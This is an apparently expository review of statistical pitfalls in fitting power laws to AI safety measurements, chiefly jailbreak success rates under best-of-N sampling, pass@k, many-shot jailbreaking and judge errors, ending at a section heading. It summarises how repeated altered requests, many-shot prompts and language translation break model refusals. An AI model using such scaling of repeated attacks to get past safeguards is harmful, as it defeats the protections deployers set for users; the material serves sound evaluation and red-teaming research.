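# Statistical pitfalls in fitting power laws to AI safety and risk metrics

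## What a power law is and which safety metrics are fitted with one

In a power law, one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, so multiplying the second by ten always multiplies the first by the same factor. AI safety researchers fit power laws to how often a language model gives a harmful answer as the number of attempts grows, and to how dangerous the worst of many queries is. They then extend the fitted curve to numbers of attempts or users far beyond any that have been tested. The reliability of these forecasts depends on how the researchers measured the data, fitted the curve and checked it.

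### Success rates over one attempt and over many

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for instructions for making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer anyway. To measure how well a model resists jailbreaks, researchers take a fixed set of harmful requests, run an attack on each one, and have a judge (usually another language model, sometimes a person) decide whether the output is harmful. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests for which the attack produced a harmful answer.

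Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, define the attack success rate (ASR) for a set of K requests as the expected value of (s_1 + … + s_K)/K, where s_i is 1 if the judge counts the attempt on request i as a success and 0 if it does not. The attack, the model and the judge all affect s_i, so an ASR describes the three together, on one particular set of requests. Changing only the judge can change the ASR a great deal. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the same repeated requests scored 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases, and 50% when a language model, Qwen3, graded the answers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published ASR comparisons compare unlike things for similar reasons.

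Testing a model with a single attempt per request is lenient, because language models choose their words partly at random and may answer a request on one try that they refused on another. Researchers therefore also report ASR@N, which counts a request as a success if at least one of N attempts on it succeeds. The failure rate, 1 − ASR@N, is the share of requests that the model still refuses after all N attempts. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of that year, on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Asked once in plain form, the model gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of them. With 100 randomly altered versions of each request the rate was 41%, and with 10,000 versions it was 78%. The ranking of attacks can also depend on N. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini had a lower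 success rate than another after one attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth.

When the tasks are problems to solve, the same measure is called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had the small model Gemma-2B try each of a set of competitive programming problems 10,000 times, and its pass@k rose from 0.02% at one attempt to 7.1% at 10,000. A single batch of n attempts per problem is enough to estimate pass@k for every k from 1 to n. If c of the n attempts on a problem are correct, the standard formula, 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), gives the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one correct attempt, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Averaging this share over the problems gives pass@k. Neighbouring points on the resulting curve share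 nearly all their data, which matters when estimating the uncertainty of a line fitted to them.

### The curve and its exponent

A power-law curve has the form y = a·N^(−b), where a is the curve's height at N = 1 and b, the curve exponent, sets how fast it falls. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a − b·log N, so a power law is a straight line with slope −b on a log-log plot, where both axes are logarithmic. A researcher can therefore read the exponent off the slope.

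With b = 0.3, multiplying the number of attempts N by ten multiplies y by 10^(−0.3), which is almost exactly one half. Each further tenfold increase in N halves y again, as long as the law holds. Reducing y to a tenth of its value takes about 2,150 times as many attempts.

For jailbreaks, the quantity y is usually the negative natural logarithm of the ASR. An ASR cannot exceed 100%, so a rising power law fitted to it directly would eventually predict an impossible number. The negative logarithm avoids this because it falls towards zero as the ASR approaches 100% and can keep falling indefinitely. Suppose −log ASR is 0.8 after 100 attempts and b is 0.3. Then −log ASR roughly halves with each tenfold increase in attempts, to 0.4 after 1,000, 0.2 after 10,000 and 0.1 after 100,000. The success rates at these four points are 45%, 67%, 82% and 90%. These numbers are invented but close to real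 ones. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) fitted the data of Hughes and colleagues and obtained b = 0.31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the other models that followed a power law, b ranged from 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.49 for GPT-4o mini. When b is 0.49, ten times as many attempts reduce −log ASR by about two thirds, compared with half in the example.

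Some researchers fit the failure rate (1 − ASR) instead of −log ASR. The two are nearly equal when the ASR is close to 100%, but they diverge as it falls. At an ASR of 82%, −log ASR is 0.20 and the failure rate is 0.18; at 45%, they are 0.80 and 0.55. They cannot both be straight lines on a log-log plot over the whole range, so the statement that "the attack follows a power law" is ambiguous unless it specifies which one is meant.

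### Curves and distributions

"Power law" can also mean a probability distribution, and confusing the two meanings causes trouble. A power-law distribution describes how often a single random quantity takes each value. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* works through the standard example, the population of cities. Human heights cluster around a typical value, and the tallest adult man on record was only 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, whereas the largest American city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town. A histogram of city sizes on log-log axes is close to a straight line, so the probability density has the form p(x) = C·x^(−γ), where γ is the density exponent. Extreme values become rare much more slowly than in an exponential or bell-shaped distribution, which statisticians call a heavy tail. *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*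 (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) adds that the law seldom holds for all values, so a fit also needs a minimum, x_min, above which it applies.

Newton's law of gravity is also a power law, because the force between two bodies falls as the inverse square of their distance. But it relates two measured quantities rather than describing how often a given force occurs. Newman mentions gravity in a footnote to exclude it, because his review covers only distributions. A curve of −log ASR against attempts is the same kind of power law as gravity, since it also relates two quantities.

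The distinction determines which statistical tools a researcher can use. Data for a distribution are a list of observations of one variable, such as the populations of a few thousand cities, and the standard estimate of the density exponent from n of them is 1 + n/Σ ln(x_i/x_min). Data for a curve are pairs of N and y, where the researcher chooses N and y is an average with its own error. The two exponents are not comparable either. Clauset and colleagues note that a density exponent of 1 or less is impossible unless the values have an upper limit, because the probabilities would not add up to one, and they put the typical range between 2 and 3. A curve exponent of 0.3, however, is ordinary. The two are easy to confuse because many authors write α for the density exponent and many others use it for the exponent of a curve.

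The classical statistical methods for heavy tails, including estimators, goodness-of-fit tests and comparisons with rival distributions, were developed for probability distributions. Most safety researchers instead fit curves that relate one variable to another. Some of the classical advice still applies, most importantly that an approximately straight line on log-log axes is weak evidence for a power law. But applying the formulas unchanged would address how one variable is distributed, not how it depends on another.

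The two kinds of power law are connected in one case. Requests differ in how likely they are to succeed on a single attempt. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the curve over many attempts follows a power law if the distribution of those likelihoods has a power-law shape near zero and, under mild conditions, only if it does. This result depends on the left tail of the distribution, which contains the hardest requests, whereas people who study cities or earthquakes look at the largest values.

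### What researchers fit to what

Safety researchers fit power laws in several settings besides repeated attempts. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues studied prompts that contain up to hundreds of examples of a model answering harmful questions. They tracked how the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer changed as the number of examples grew. This metric is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful text, averaged over target questions. It needs no judge, and it can show changes in probability far too small to detect by sampling. Their formula adds a constant K to the power law, a floor below which the metric cannot fall. The log-log plot is straight only if K is zero. If K is positive, the curve flattens out, but this may be hard to see over a short range.

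*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies many different queries rather than many attempts at the same one. Each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled output shows the unwanted behaviour. The paper takes the elicitation probability that only the top 1/n of queries exceed, which is roughly the value to expect for the worst of n queries, and fits a power law to its negative logarithm. The curve is derived from the tail of a distribution, and it is the closest of the safety fits to the classical theory.

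| Fitted quantity | Plotted against | Form of the curve | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log ASR@N | attempts per request, N | a·N^(−b) | Hughes and colleagues |
| −log pass@k | attempts per problem, k | a·k^(−b) | Brown and colleagues |
| Negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer | examples in the prompt, n | a·n^(−b) + K | Anil and colleagues |
| −log of the elicitation probability that the top 1/n of queries exceed | number of queries, n | a·n^(−b) | Jones and colleagues |
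| Training loss (the model's error in predicting text) | training compute, C | a·C^(−b) + constant | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Average log pass rate on coding problems | training compute, C | power law | GPT-4, as Brown and colleagues report |

The fits in the table are less alike than they look, because the same exponent can describe a small increase in probability in one setting and a thousandfold increase in another. Halving the negative logarithm of a probability means taking the square root of that probability, so the effect depends on the starting probability. An ASR of 67% rises to 82%, while a query's one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output rises to one in a thousand, and at the next halving to about 3%.

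Researchers also average different quantities. With an ASR, they average successes over requests and then take the logarithm, whereas Anil and colleagues take the logarithm for each question and then average. A single request with a one-in-a-billion chance of success contributes about 21 to the sum of logarithms and can dominate it. The same request can lower an ASR over 159 requests by at most 0.6 percentage points.

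### Why the fits are wanted, and what they must answer

Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, and the traffic of deployed models at billions of queries a day. A test of that size will almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in ten million queries, though the failure will occur many times a day in deployment. Repeated attacks are also hard to measure at scale, since ten thousand attempts on each of 159 requests can produce as many as 1.59 million outputs for one model and one attack. Generating that many outputs can be affordable. Hughes and colleagues spent $9 on 100 attempts per request against GPT-4o, so 10,000 could have cost at most $900. But every new model, attack and defence requires another measurement, people may have to check the judge's verdicts, and a determined attacker could make more than 10,000 attempts. Feng and colleagues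 call direct measurement at large N "often prohibitively expensive". Researchers therefore fit curves to the results of smaller tests to try to predict failures before they happen.

Any fit that makes this promise has four questions to answer.

A power law has the same exponent for all N. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that a single exponent describes repeated jailbreak attempts, and proposes a model in which the local exponent, the slope of the log-log curve at a given number of attempts N, slowly rises. If that is correct, a straight line fitted to the early attempts on log-log axes will underestimate how often the attack succeeds later.

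A small error in the exponent b causes a larger error in the prediction the further the fit is extrapolated. Over a thousandfold extrapolation, the fitted quantity falls to 18% of its starting value if b = 0.25 and to 9% if b = 0.35, but the difference between those two exponents would be hard to see on a plot of the original data.

Researchers can test whether a curve holds outside the data by fitting it to a small part of their data and predicting the rest, which is called back-testing. Hughes and colleagues predicted the result of 10,000 text attempts from the first 1,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, and Jones and colleagues checked forecasts across up to three orders of magnitude. Forecasting from an evaluation of a thousand queries to a day's traffic of a billion spans six orders of magnitude.

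Error bars show only part of a forecast's uncertainty, and which part depends on what the researcher varied. Hughes and colleagues computed theirs by reshuffling the recorded attempts on the same 159 requests, so the error bars reflect chance variation in the attempts but not in the choice of requests. Biroli resampled the requests themselves, which gives error bars that look the same on a graph but measure a different source of uncertainty.

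## How averaging over prompts produces a power law in the number of attempts

Suppose that a prompt, whether a harmful request or a problem to solve, has the same chance p of success at every attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all N attempts fail is then (1−p)^N, which falls exponentially with N, much faster than a power law. With p = 1%, this chance drops from 37% after 100 attempts to 0.004% after 1,000, whereas a power law with b = 0.3 would only halve over the same range. Yet the chance of failure averaged over many prompts looks like a power law, and Schaeffer and colleagues set out to explain why.

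They first drew a separate curve for each prompt. They used the Pythia models (a family of open language models of different sizes) on 128 mathematics problems, and better-known models such as Claude and GPT-4o on the 159 HarmBench requests. Each curve fell exponentially. This check is weaker than it looks, because they computed each curve from the prompt's total count of successes with the standard pass@k formula. When k is well below the total number of attempts, that formula gives a nearly exponential curve regardless of the order in which the successes came. The exponential depends on the assumption that attempts are independent. Brown and colleagues satisfied this assumption by generating every attempt separately, with the same prompt and settings.

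### A mixture of exponentials

The average failure rate is a mixture of exponentials, some fast and some very slow. A prompt with success chance p typically needs about 1/p attempts to succeed, so the prompts still without a success after N attempts are mostly those with p below 1/N. If 20% of prompts have p below 1/100, 10% below 1/1,000, and 5% below 1/10,000, the average failure rate roughly halves with each tenfold increase in attempts. A power law with b = 0.3 would give the same pattern, even though the failure rate for each prompt falls exponentially.

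The Beta distribution makes this exact. Beta(α, β) is a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, with density proportional to p^(α−1)·(1−p)^(β−1) and mean α/(α+β). Multiplying that density by (1−p)^N just changes β to β+N, so the average of (1−p)^N has a closed form:

failure rate = Γ(α+β)·Γ(β+N) / [Γ(β)·Γ(α+β+N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. As N grows, Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N) approaches N^(−α), so the failure rate approaches [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)]·N^(−α). The curve exponent is therefore α, and β affects only the height of the curve.

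Feng and colleagues used α = 0.4 and β = 4 to test an estimator on simulated data. The table uses the same values. Its last two columns give the negative of the average slope on a log-log plot between each N and 10N.

| Attempts N | ASR@N | Failure rate | Limit, 1.69·N^(−0.4) | Exponent of failure rate | Exponent of −log ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 90.9% | 169% | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 40.7% | 59.3% | 67.3% | 0.35 | 0.47 |
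| 100 | 73.6% | 26.4% | 26.8% | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | 10.6% | 10.7% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 95.8% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.40 | 0.41 |

If every prompt had the average success chance of 9.1%, more than 99.9% of them would succeed within 100 attempts, not 74%. The limiting formula gives an impossible failure rate above 100% at one attempt, but it is accurate from about 100 attempts onwards. For smaller N, Feng and colleagues replace N in the formula with N + β + (α−1)/2, which gives the correct success rate of 40.7% at ten attempts. Fitting −log ASR, shown in the last column, can overestimate the exponent. Between 10 and 1,000 attempts the exponent averages 0.45, although the data follow the theory exactly and the true limit is 0.40.

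The slowdown comes entirely from the changing mix of prompts, as the easy ones succeed and drop out while each remaining prompt stays as hard as it was. After j failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds, averaged over the remaining prompts, is α/(α+β+j). In the example, this average is 9.1% on the first attempt, 0.38% on the 101st and 0.004% on the 10,001st. The local exponent at large N is approximately N times this average, so a true power law requires the average to fall in proportion to 1/N.

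Risk grows slowly with the number of attempts when α is small. Cutting the failure rate to a tenth takes about 316 times as many attempts when α = 0.4 and about 18 times as many when α = 0.8. Feng and colleagues say at one point that a small α means rapid amplification, which contradicts their own formula.

### The shape of the distribution near zero

The argument holds for any distribution of p, Beta or not, whose density is close to C·p^(b−1) when p is small. For large N, (1−p)^N is nearly e^(−Np), which is negligible unless p is around 1/N or less, so only the density at small p affects the average. Substituting z = Np turns the average into C·N^(−b) times the integral of e^(−z)·z^(b−1), and that integral is Γ(b). The failure rate therefore approaches C·Γ(b)·N^(−b).

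This is the sufficiency theorem of Schaeffer and colleagues. Their necessity theorem proves the converse, that if −log of the average success rate approaches A·N^(−b), then the density of p must approach [A/Γ(b)]·p^(b−1) near zero. The necessity theorem assumes that no prompts have p exactly zero and that the density is continuous near zero, without wild oscillations.

A flat density, where p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, gives b = 1, and the failure rate is exactly 1/(N+1). When b is below 1, the density rises without limit as p approaches zero. The exponents for jailbreaks, 0.26 to 0.49, imply densities proportional to p raised to a power between −0.74 and −0.51, so very resistant requests are much more common than under a flat density.

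Both theorems describe the limit of infinitely many attempts, but experiments use far fewer. A prompt with a one-in-a-million chance of success and a prompt with a one-in-a-billion chance will both almost certainly fail in all of 10,000 attempts. A straight curve up to 10,000 attempts is therefore evidence about the density down to roughly p = 1/10,000, but hardly any evidence about the density at smaller p.

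*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), which builds an estimator on the Beta mixture, shows how a power law fitted to early attempts can overestimate later success. In its example, the failure rate is the sum of a large, steep power law and a small, shallow one. If the failure rate after N attempts is 0.95·N^(−0.5) + 0.05·N^(−0.1), for instance, the local exponent falls from 0.45 at ten attempts, where the steep term dominates, to 0.13 at a million, where the shallow term does.

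### The waiting time until the first success

We can also express this result as a heavy-tailed distribution. Pick a prompt at random and let T be the number of attempts until its first success. The probability that T exceeds N is the failure rate after N attempts, so ASR@N is the cumulative distribution of T. If the failure rate falls as N^(−b), then T has a power-law distribution with density exponent γ = b + 1. The fitted b of 0.31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet corresponds to γ = 1.31, which gives a much heavier tail than the usual exponents of 2 to 3.

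When b is 1 or less, the mean of T is infinite, because it equals the sum of the failure rates over all N, and that sum diverges. In the Beta example, the mean is infinite even though half the prompts succeed within 18 attempts. The average an experimenter measures would therefore depend on the cap on attempts per prompt. It is about 40 with a cap of 100, about 700 with a cap of 10,000, and about 11,200 with a cap of a million.

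*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects someone who works through a large pool of problems, attempting each one until it is solved. When b is below 1, which the paper calls the common case, the number of solved problems grows only as the total number of attempts raised to the power b. With b = 0.4, a hundredfold increase in attempts yields about 6.3 times as many solutions. Moving to another problem after every failure makes the growth linear, because a failure is evidence that the problem is hard. The same transition occurs in the physics of random walks, where particles spread unusually slowly when their mean waiting time is infinite.

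If the form that most researchers fit, ASR@N = exp(−a·N^(−b)), holds for every N, then the logarithm of T follows a Gumbel distribution, as *DecompRL* (2026) points out. This distribution classically describes the largest of many random values. Its peak is at (log a)/b, although the paper prints this with a minus sign. With the values that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the peak corresponds to about 52 attempts. *DecompRL* suggests that a problem might be as hard as the hardest of several hidden components, which would explain the Gumbel shape. This is an interpretation of the fitted formula, and other distributions of T have the same tail.

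### Distributions that do not give a power law

If every p lies above some positive minimum, the failure rate must eventually fall exponentially, at the rate of the hardest prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues prove this for several cases, including one where p is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between a minimum and a maximum. In that case, the success rate rises linearly with log N before the exponential decline in failures begins. If p ranges from one in 100,000 to one in ten, each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 25 percentage points. Brown and colleagues reported nearly this pattern for Llama-3 and Gemma models over several orders of magnitude, so a smooth and predictable curve is not necessarily a power law.

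A density can also extend to zero but be too thin there to produce a power law. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) proves that if the density near zero is at most a constant multiple of exp(−c/p^α), for some positive c and α, the failure rate falls faster than any power of N.

The log-normal distribution, the most common rival to a power law, has the same effect, though much more gradually. The average of e^(−Np) over a log-normal p has no convenient exact formula, so statisticians use the numerical and asymptotic approximations discussed in *The Laplace transform of the lognormal distribution* (2018). *Scalable expectation propagation for generalized linear models* (2024) works through one that locates the value of ln p contributing most to the average. Differentiating this approximation gives a local exponent of about W(N·m·σ²)/σ² for large N. Here m is the median of p, σ is the standard deviation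 of ln p, and W is the Lambert function, which satisfies W(x)·e^(W(x)) = x.

The exponent never becomes constant, because W keeps growing roughly logarithmically. With a median of one in 1,000 and σ = 3, the exponent is about 0.6 at 100,000 attempts, 1.0 at ten million and 1.5 at a billion. A straight line fitted to the early attempts would therefore underestimate later success, the opposite of the error in Kazdan and colleagues' example. Each tenfold increase in N adds at most about 2.3/σ² to the exponent. If the difficulties are very widely spread, say σ = 6, the increase is only 0.06, and the bend would be hard to see in data spanning two or three orders of magnitude.

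A real test set is a finite list of prompts, so it has no density. Its failure rate is a sum of finitely many exponentials and must end as an exponential once only the hardest prompt is left, though the power law can still hold over a long intermediate range. In the Beta example, the hardest of 159 prompts typically has a p of about six in ten million, so the final exponential would appear only after a million attempts or more. The data become sparse long before that. After 10,000 attempts, a failure rate of 4.2% means that fewer than seven prompts remain on average, and those few determine the end of the curve.

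In the exception that Schaeffer and colleagues discuss, −log ASR fell faster than any power law against Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They explain that all 159 requests succeeded within the 10,000 attempts allowed, so the model lacked the left tail that a power law needs. This explanation fits the data for those requests, but the experiment cannot show whether a larger population of similar requests would have no left tail or a thin one. If 0.3% of that population would resist 10,000 attempts, a sample of 159 would contain none of them 62% of the time.

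Prompts with p = 0 have the opposite effect. They never succeed, so the failure rate levels off at their share of the set, and the local exponent falls towards zero. Brown and colleagues found an example in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved all but one of 128 problems within 10,000 attempts, and the exception had a wrong reference answer. The smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct sometimes gave that wrong answer and was marked correct. So a plateau can depend on the model and the answer key as well as on the problem.

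An experiment cannot establish that p is exactly zero. Zero successes in 10,000 attempts show only, with 95% confidence, that p is below about three in 10,000. All the Pythia models scored zero on a set of competitive programming problems after 10,000 attempts each, but that result doesn't show whether their curves would rise after a million attempts or stay at zero.

### One exponent for the prompts and the model together

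Since b describes how the success chances are distributed, it depends on the prompts, model, attack and judge. Feng and colleagues likewise call their fitted α and β "not universal constants".

Ordinary choices in assembling a test set can change the exponent a great deal. Suppose a benchmark designer discards every prompt that never succeeded in 100 pilot attempts. A prompt with a very small p passes this filter with probability about 100p, so the density near zero changes from p^(b−1) to p^b, and the exponent rises from b to b + 1. In the Beta example, it rises from 0.4 to 1.4, and the failure rate after 10,000 fresh attempts drops from 4.2% to 0.02%, even though the model is exactly as vulnerable as before. Adding prompts can lower the exponent, since a small group of very hard ones eventually dominates the average.

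Experiments also show that the power law depends on the prompts. Brown and colleagues found that the power-law form fitted most of their curves well but fitted Llama-3-8B-Instruct poorly on MiniF2F-MATH, where the model has to write formal proofs.

Changing the model but not the prompts also changes the fitted exponent. On the same 128 mathematics problems, Schaeffer and colleagues obtained b = 0.19 for the smallest Pythia model and 0.37 for the largest. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) offers a theoretical reason, using a simplified, mathematically solvable linear model. In that model, the chance of success on one try depends on how far the prediction is from the target after training, so training can change the hard end of the distribution.

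But some of the difference between the Pythia models may come from the fitting. Brown and colleagues observed that the curves of models from one family nearly coincide when shifted sideways on a logarithmic axis. If the shift were exact, moving to a better model would multiply every small p by the same factor and leave b unchanged. The fitted values of b could still differ if the curves bend, because a straight line fitted to a weaker model would describe an earlier, flatter stretch of the same curve.

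Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures about why so many test sets have a density close to a power law near zero. Benchmark designers may deliberately choose problems with a wide spread of difficulty, and researchers may pay more attention to results that show a striking pattern. Neither is a reason to expect the same exponent, or any power law, in the requests that real users send.

### Levi's model and correlated attempts

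*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) had already derived a power law from a Beta mixture. In the model, a system has memorised every answer but sometimes fails to retrieve one, and each item has its own probability of failure, drawn from a Beta distribution. A perfect checker recognises any correct answer. Levi multiplies the success rate by a constant, which allows for a plateau below 100%. Fitting the model to the curves of Brown and colleagues gave an exponent of about 0.35.

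He then showed that a different mechanism fits the same curves about as well. In this model, all items are equally difficult, but the attempts on each are correlated, so each attempt adds less than the last. N attempts count as 1 + 2^(−κ) + 3^(−κ) + … + N^(−κ) independent ones, where κ sets how quickly the value of an extra attempt declines. When κ = 0, the attempts are independent and the failure rate falls exponentially. When κ is between 0 and 1, it falls more slowly than an exponential but faster than any power law. It follows a true power law only when κ = 1, and it levels off when κ is above 1.

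The choice between the two mechanisms matters for forecasts. In the Beta example, setting κ to about 0.77 gives the correlated model the same success rates as the mixture at one attempt and at 10,000. At 100 attempts, the correlated model predicts a success rate of 57%, compared with 74% for the mixture. At a million attempts, the mixture predicts that 0.67% of prompts will still have no success, more than a hundred times the correlated model's figure of about 0.005%.

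Many models lead to the same curve, so a good fit does not show which mechanism produced the data. This is a weakness for extrapolation, though Levi regards it as a strength because it suggests a universal pattern. His evidence that attempts are correlated comes from a small image-generating network that tried repeatedly to reconstruct 400 pictures of clothing. He multiplied the errors from pairs of attempts and averaged the products over the pictures. But pictures that are harder to reconstruct would raise those averages even if the attempts on each picture were independent.

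The success counts for individual prompts are more informative and favour the mixture. When Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 10,000 attempts at each of the 128 GSM8K problems, it solved 84 problems in at least three quarters of its attempts and 5 problems in at most a tenth. That spread is hard to explain if all the problems are equally difficult.

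## How judges, stopping rules and duplicate attempts distort the curve

A judge decides which outputs count as successes, and judges make mistakes. A rate of false positives that hardly matters at one attempt can dominate the curve at thousands, because ASR@N counts a request as a success if even one of its N outputs is flagged. The curve also depends on when the experimenter stops sampling, whether the attempts differ from each other, and how the analysis treats requests that never succeed.

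### False positives accumulate

Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags a fraction f of its refusals. If the judge's errors are independent, the measured ASR after N attempts per request is 1 − (1−f)^N. When f is 0.1%, the measured ASR rises from 0.1% after one attempt to 9.5% after 100, 63% after 1,000 and more than 99.9% after 10,000.

If the model sometimes complies, an attempt counts as a failure only when the model gives no harmful answer and the judge raises no false flag. The chance of that is (1−f)(1−p), so the measured failure rate after N attempts is the true rate multiplied by (1−f)^N. This adds about f·N to the local exponent. With f at one in 1,000, a true power law with b = 0.4 would show a local exponent of 0.5 at 100 attempts and 1.4 at 1,000. A researcher could easily mistake the resulting bend in the curve for a thin left tail.

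Harmful answers that the judge misses distort the curve less than false positives do. If the judge misses half of them at random, each request's success probability per attempt, p, halves, and the curve shifts sideways as if each success took twice as many attempts. The exponent at large N stays the same. But if the judge never recognises the harmful answers to a particular request, that request's measured p is zero and it adds to a plateau.

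### Two audits of judges

Biroli had two judges score the same 12 million outputs from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on 400 harmful requests. Granite Guardian, a safety classifier from IBM, flagged 4.4% of the outputs, while a classifier released with HarmBench flagged 0.3%. Biroli then took 500 outputs from a separate run of 10,000 attempts per request and labelled them by hand, without seeing the judges' verdicts. By these labels, 14% of Granite's flags were correct, compared with 79% of the HarmBench classifier's flags and 88% of the flags the two judges shared.

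ASR@N depends on the number of false flags per request, so a judge can distort it even when 79% of its flags are correct. The audit implies that the HarmBench classifier raised about 2,300 false flags over the four million outputs, or almost six per request. If each false flag were equally likely to fall on any request, they would mark 99.7% of the requests as broken even if the model had refused every time. Counting only outputs that both judges flagged leaves about 1.6 false flags per request, which could still mark 80% of the requests as broken.

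Judge errors matter most on the hardest requests, where real successes are rare. On the 20 hardest, only 2 of the 97 hand-labelled outputs that only Granite had flagged were harmful. Granite flagged about 1.4% of all outputs on these requests, so a request that the model always refused would be counted as a success within a few hundred attempts. The hardest requests determine the end of the curve, so the end of Granite's curve mostly reflects its errors. Correcting for a single error rate across all requests would not remove them. When Biroli added such a rate to the fit, the best value was 0.3%, less than a quarter of the rate on those 20 requests.

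The audit also found 3 harmful outputs among 96 that both judges had passed. Both judges passed 3.8 million outputs, so a 3% miss rate would mean about 120,000 missed harmful outputs, compared with about 29,000 that at least one judge caught. The 95% interval for that rate runs from 1% to 9%, and even at 1% the judges would have missed more harmful outputs than they caught.

The same accumulation of false positives may explain much of the gap between the success rates from the refusal-phrase check (100%) and Qwen3 (50%) in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. The paper sent 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open model from Meta, 100 times each. With one attempt per request, both checks had given 0%. One author's informal reading of the repeated answers put the success rate at about 42%. Some outputs that passed the phrase check were incoherent text containing words from the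 request. If the check wrongly passed 7% of outputs, it would have a 96% chance of marking all 50 requests as broken even if the model never complied.

A judge's error rates differ between models and between attacks, so using the same judge throughout does not make a comparison fair. Chouldechova and colleagues write the measured single-attempt rate as TPR·s + FPR·(1−s), where s is the true rate, TPR is the share of harmful answers the judge flags, and FPR is the share of harmless answers it flags. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time about each. But the measured rates are 46% and 60%, because most of the judge's errors are missed harmful answers for one system and false flags for the other. In a more extreme case from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translating the requests into less common languages scored 96.0% under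 the phrase check and 2.7% under Qwen3. For one model, 31 of the 50 answers selected for scoring just translated the request back into English.

### Stopping at the first success

An experimenter who only wants to know ASR@N can save money by no longer attempting a request once it has succeeded. Hughes and colleagues did this, with a limit of 10,000 attempts. To avoid stopping on a false positive, they ignored flagged outputs that had 50 words or fewer or nearly repeated the request. People then reviewed every remaining flag and, if they rejected it, changed the request back to a failure.

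A run ends at the first flagged success, even if that flag is later reclassified as false. A request that drew a false flag at attempt 300 and would have succeeded at attempt 2,000 therefore counts as unbroken after 10,000 attempts, so the corrected curve levels off too early. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge such plateaus for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, and write that the reclassification "incorrectly suggests a performance limit".

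The height of the plateau depends on how often a real success comes before a false flag. If each attempt has probability p of a real success and about f of a false flag, the run ends on a real success with probability about p/(p+f). When p is one in 10,000 and f is one in 1,000, the run ends on a false flag about ten times out of eleven. The table shows the effect on the earlier Beta example (α = 0.4, β = 4) with f at one in 1,000.

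| Attempts N | True failure rate | Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | Stopped at first flag, then corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26.4% | 23.9% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 10.6% | 3.9% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 4.2% | 0.0002% | 15% |

The judge's verdicts make the model look far weaker than it is if nobody corrects them. Having humans correct them after the attempts stop makes the model look stronger, and more attempts would not bring the last column below about 15%.

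Hughes and colleagues suggest resuming the runs where they stopped. Without new data, an analyst can enter the request in the example as "no success in 300 attempts" instead of "no success in 10,000", and compute each step of the curve only from requests still running at that step. Medical statisticians treat patients who leave a trial early the same way. The method is unbiased if false flags are equally common on easy and hard requests. They were not in Biroli's audit, where Granite's rate was 1.4% on the 20 hardest requests and nearly 4% on the others.

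Stopping when a judge reports a success also makes the data depend on that judge. Rescoring the outputs with a stricter judge can remove recorded successes, but it cannot find later ones because sampling had already stopped. Biroli could compare judges because the experiment kept generating outputs regardless of the verdicts.

Stopping at the first success also changes how p should be estimated. With a fixed number of attempts n, the number of successes c follows a binomial distribution, and c/n is an unbiased estimate of p. A run that stops at the first success always has exactly one success, and the number of attempts, T, is random. Estimating p as 1/T gives too high an answer on average, because an early success makes 1/T very large. When p is 1%, the average of 1/T is 4.7%. The pass@k formula does not avoid this bias, but a likelihood fit does if each request enters with its own T. The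 probability of the record is then p(1−p)^(T−1), which depends on p in the same way as the probability of one success in T binomial attempts.

Reshuffling the attempts has the same problem. Hughes and colleagues say they resampled each stopped record without replacement and stopped again at the success. A record that ends at attempt T contains one success, and reshuffling moves it to a random place between 1 and T, so it can come earlier but never later. If the true failure rate followed a power law with b = 0.4 up to a limit of 10,000 attempts, the reshuffled rate would be about 29% too low at small N and correct at the limit. The curve would flatten as it approached the limit, and its exponent would average 0.26 instead of 0.40 over the last tenfold increase in N.

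### Attempts that are not distinct

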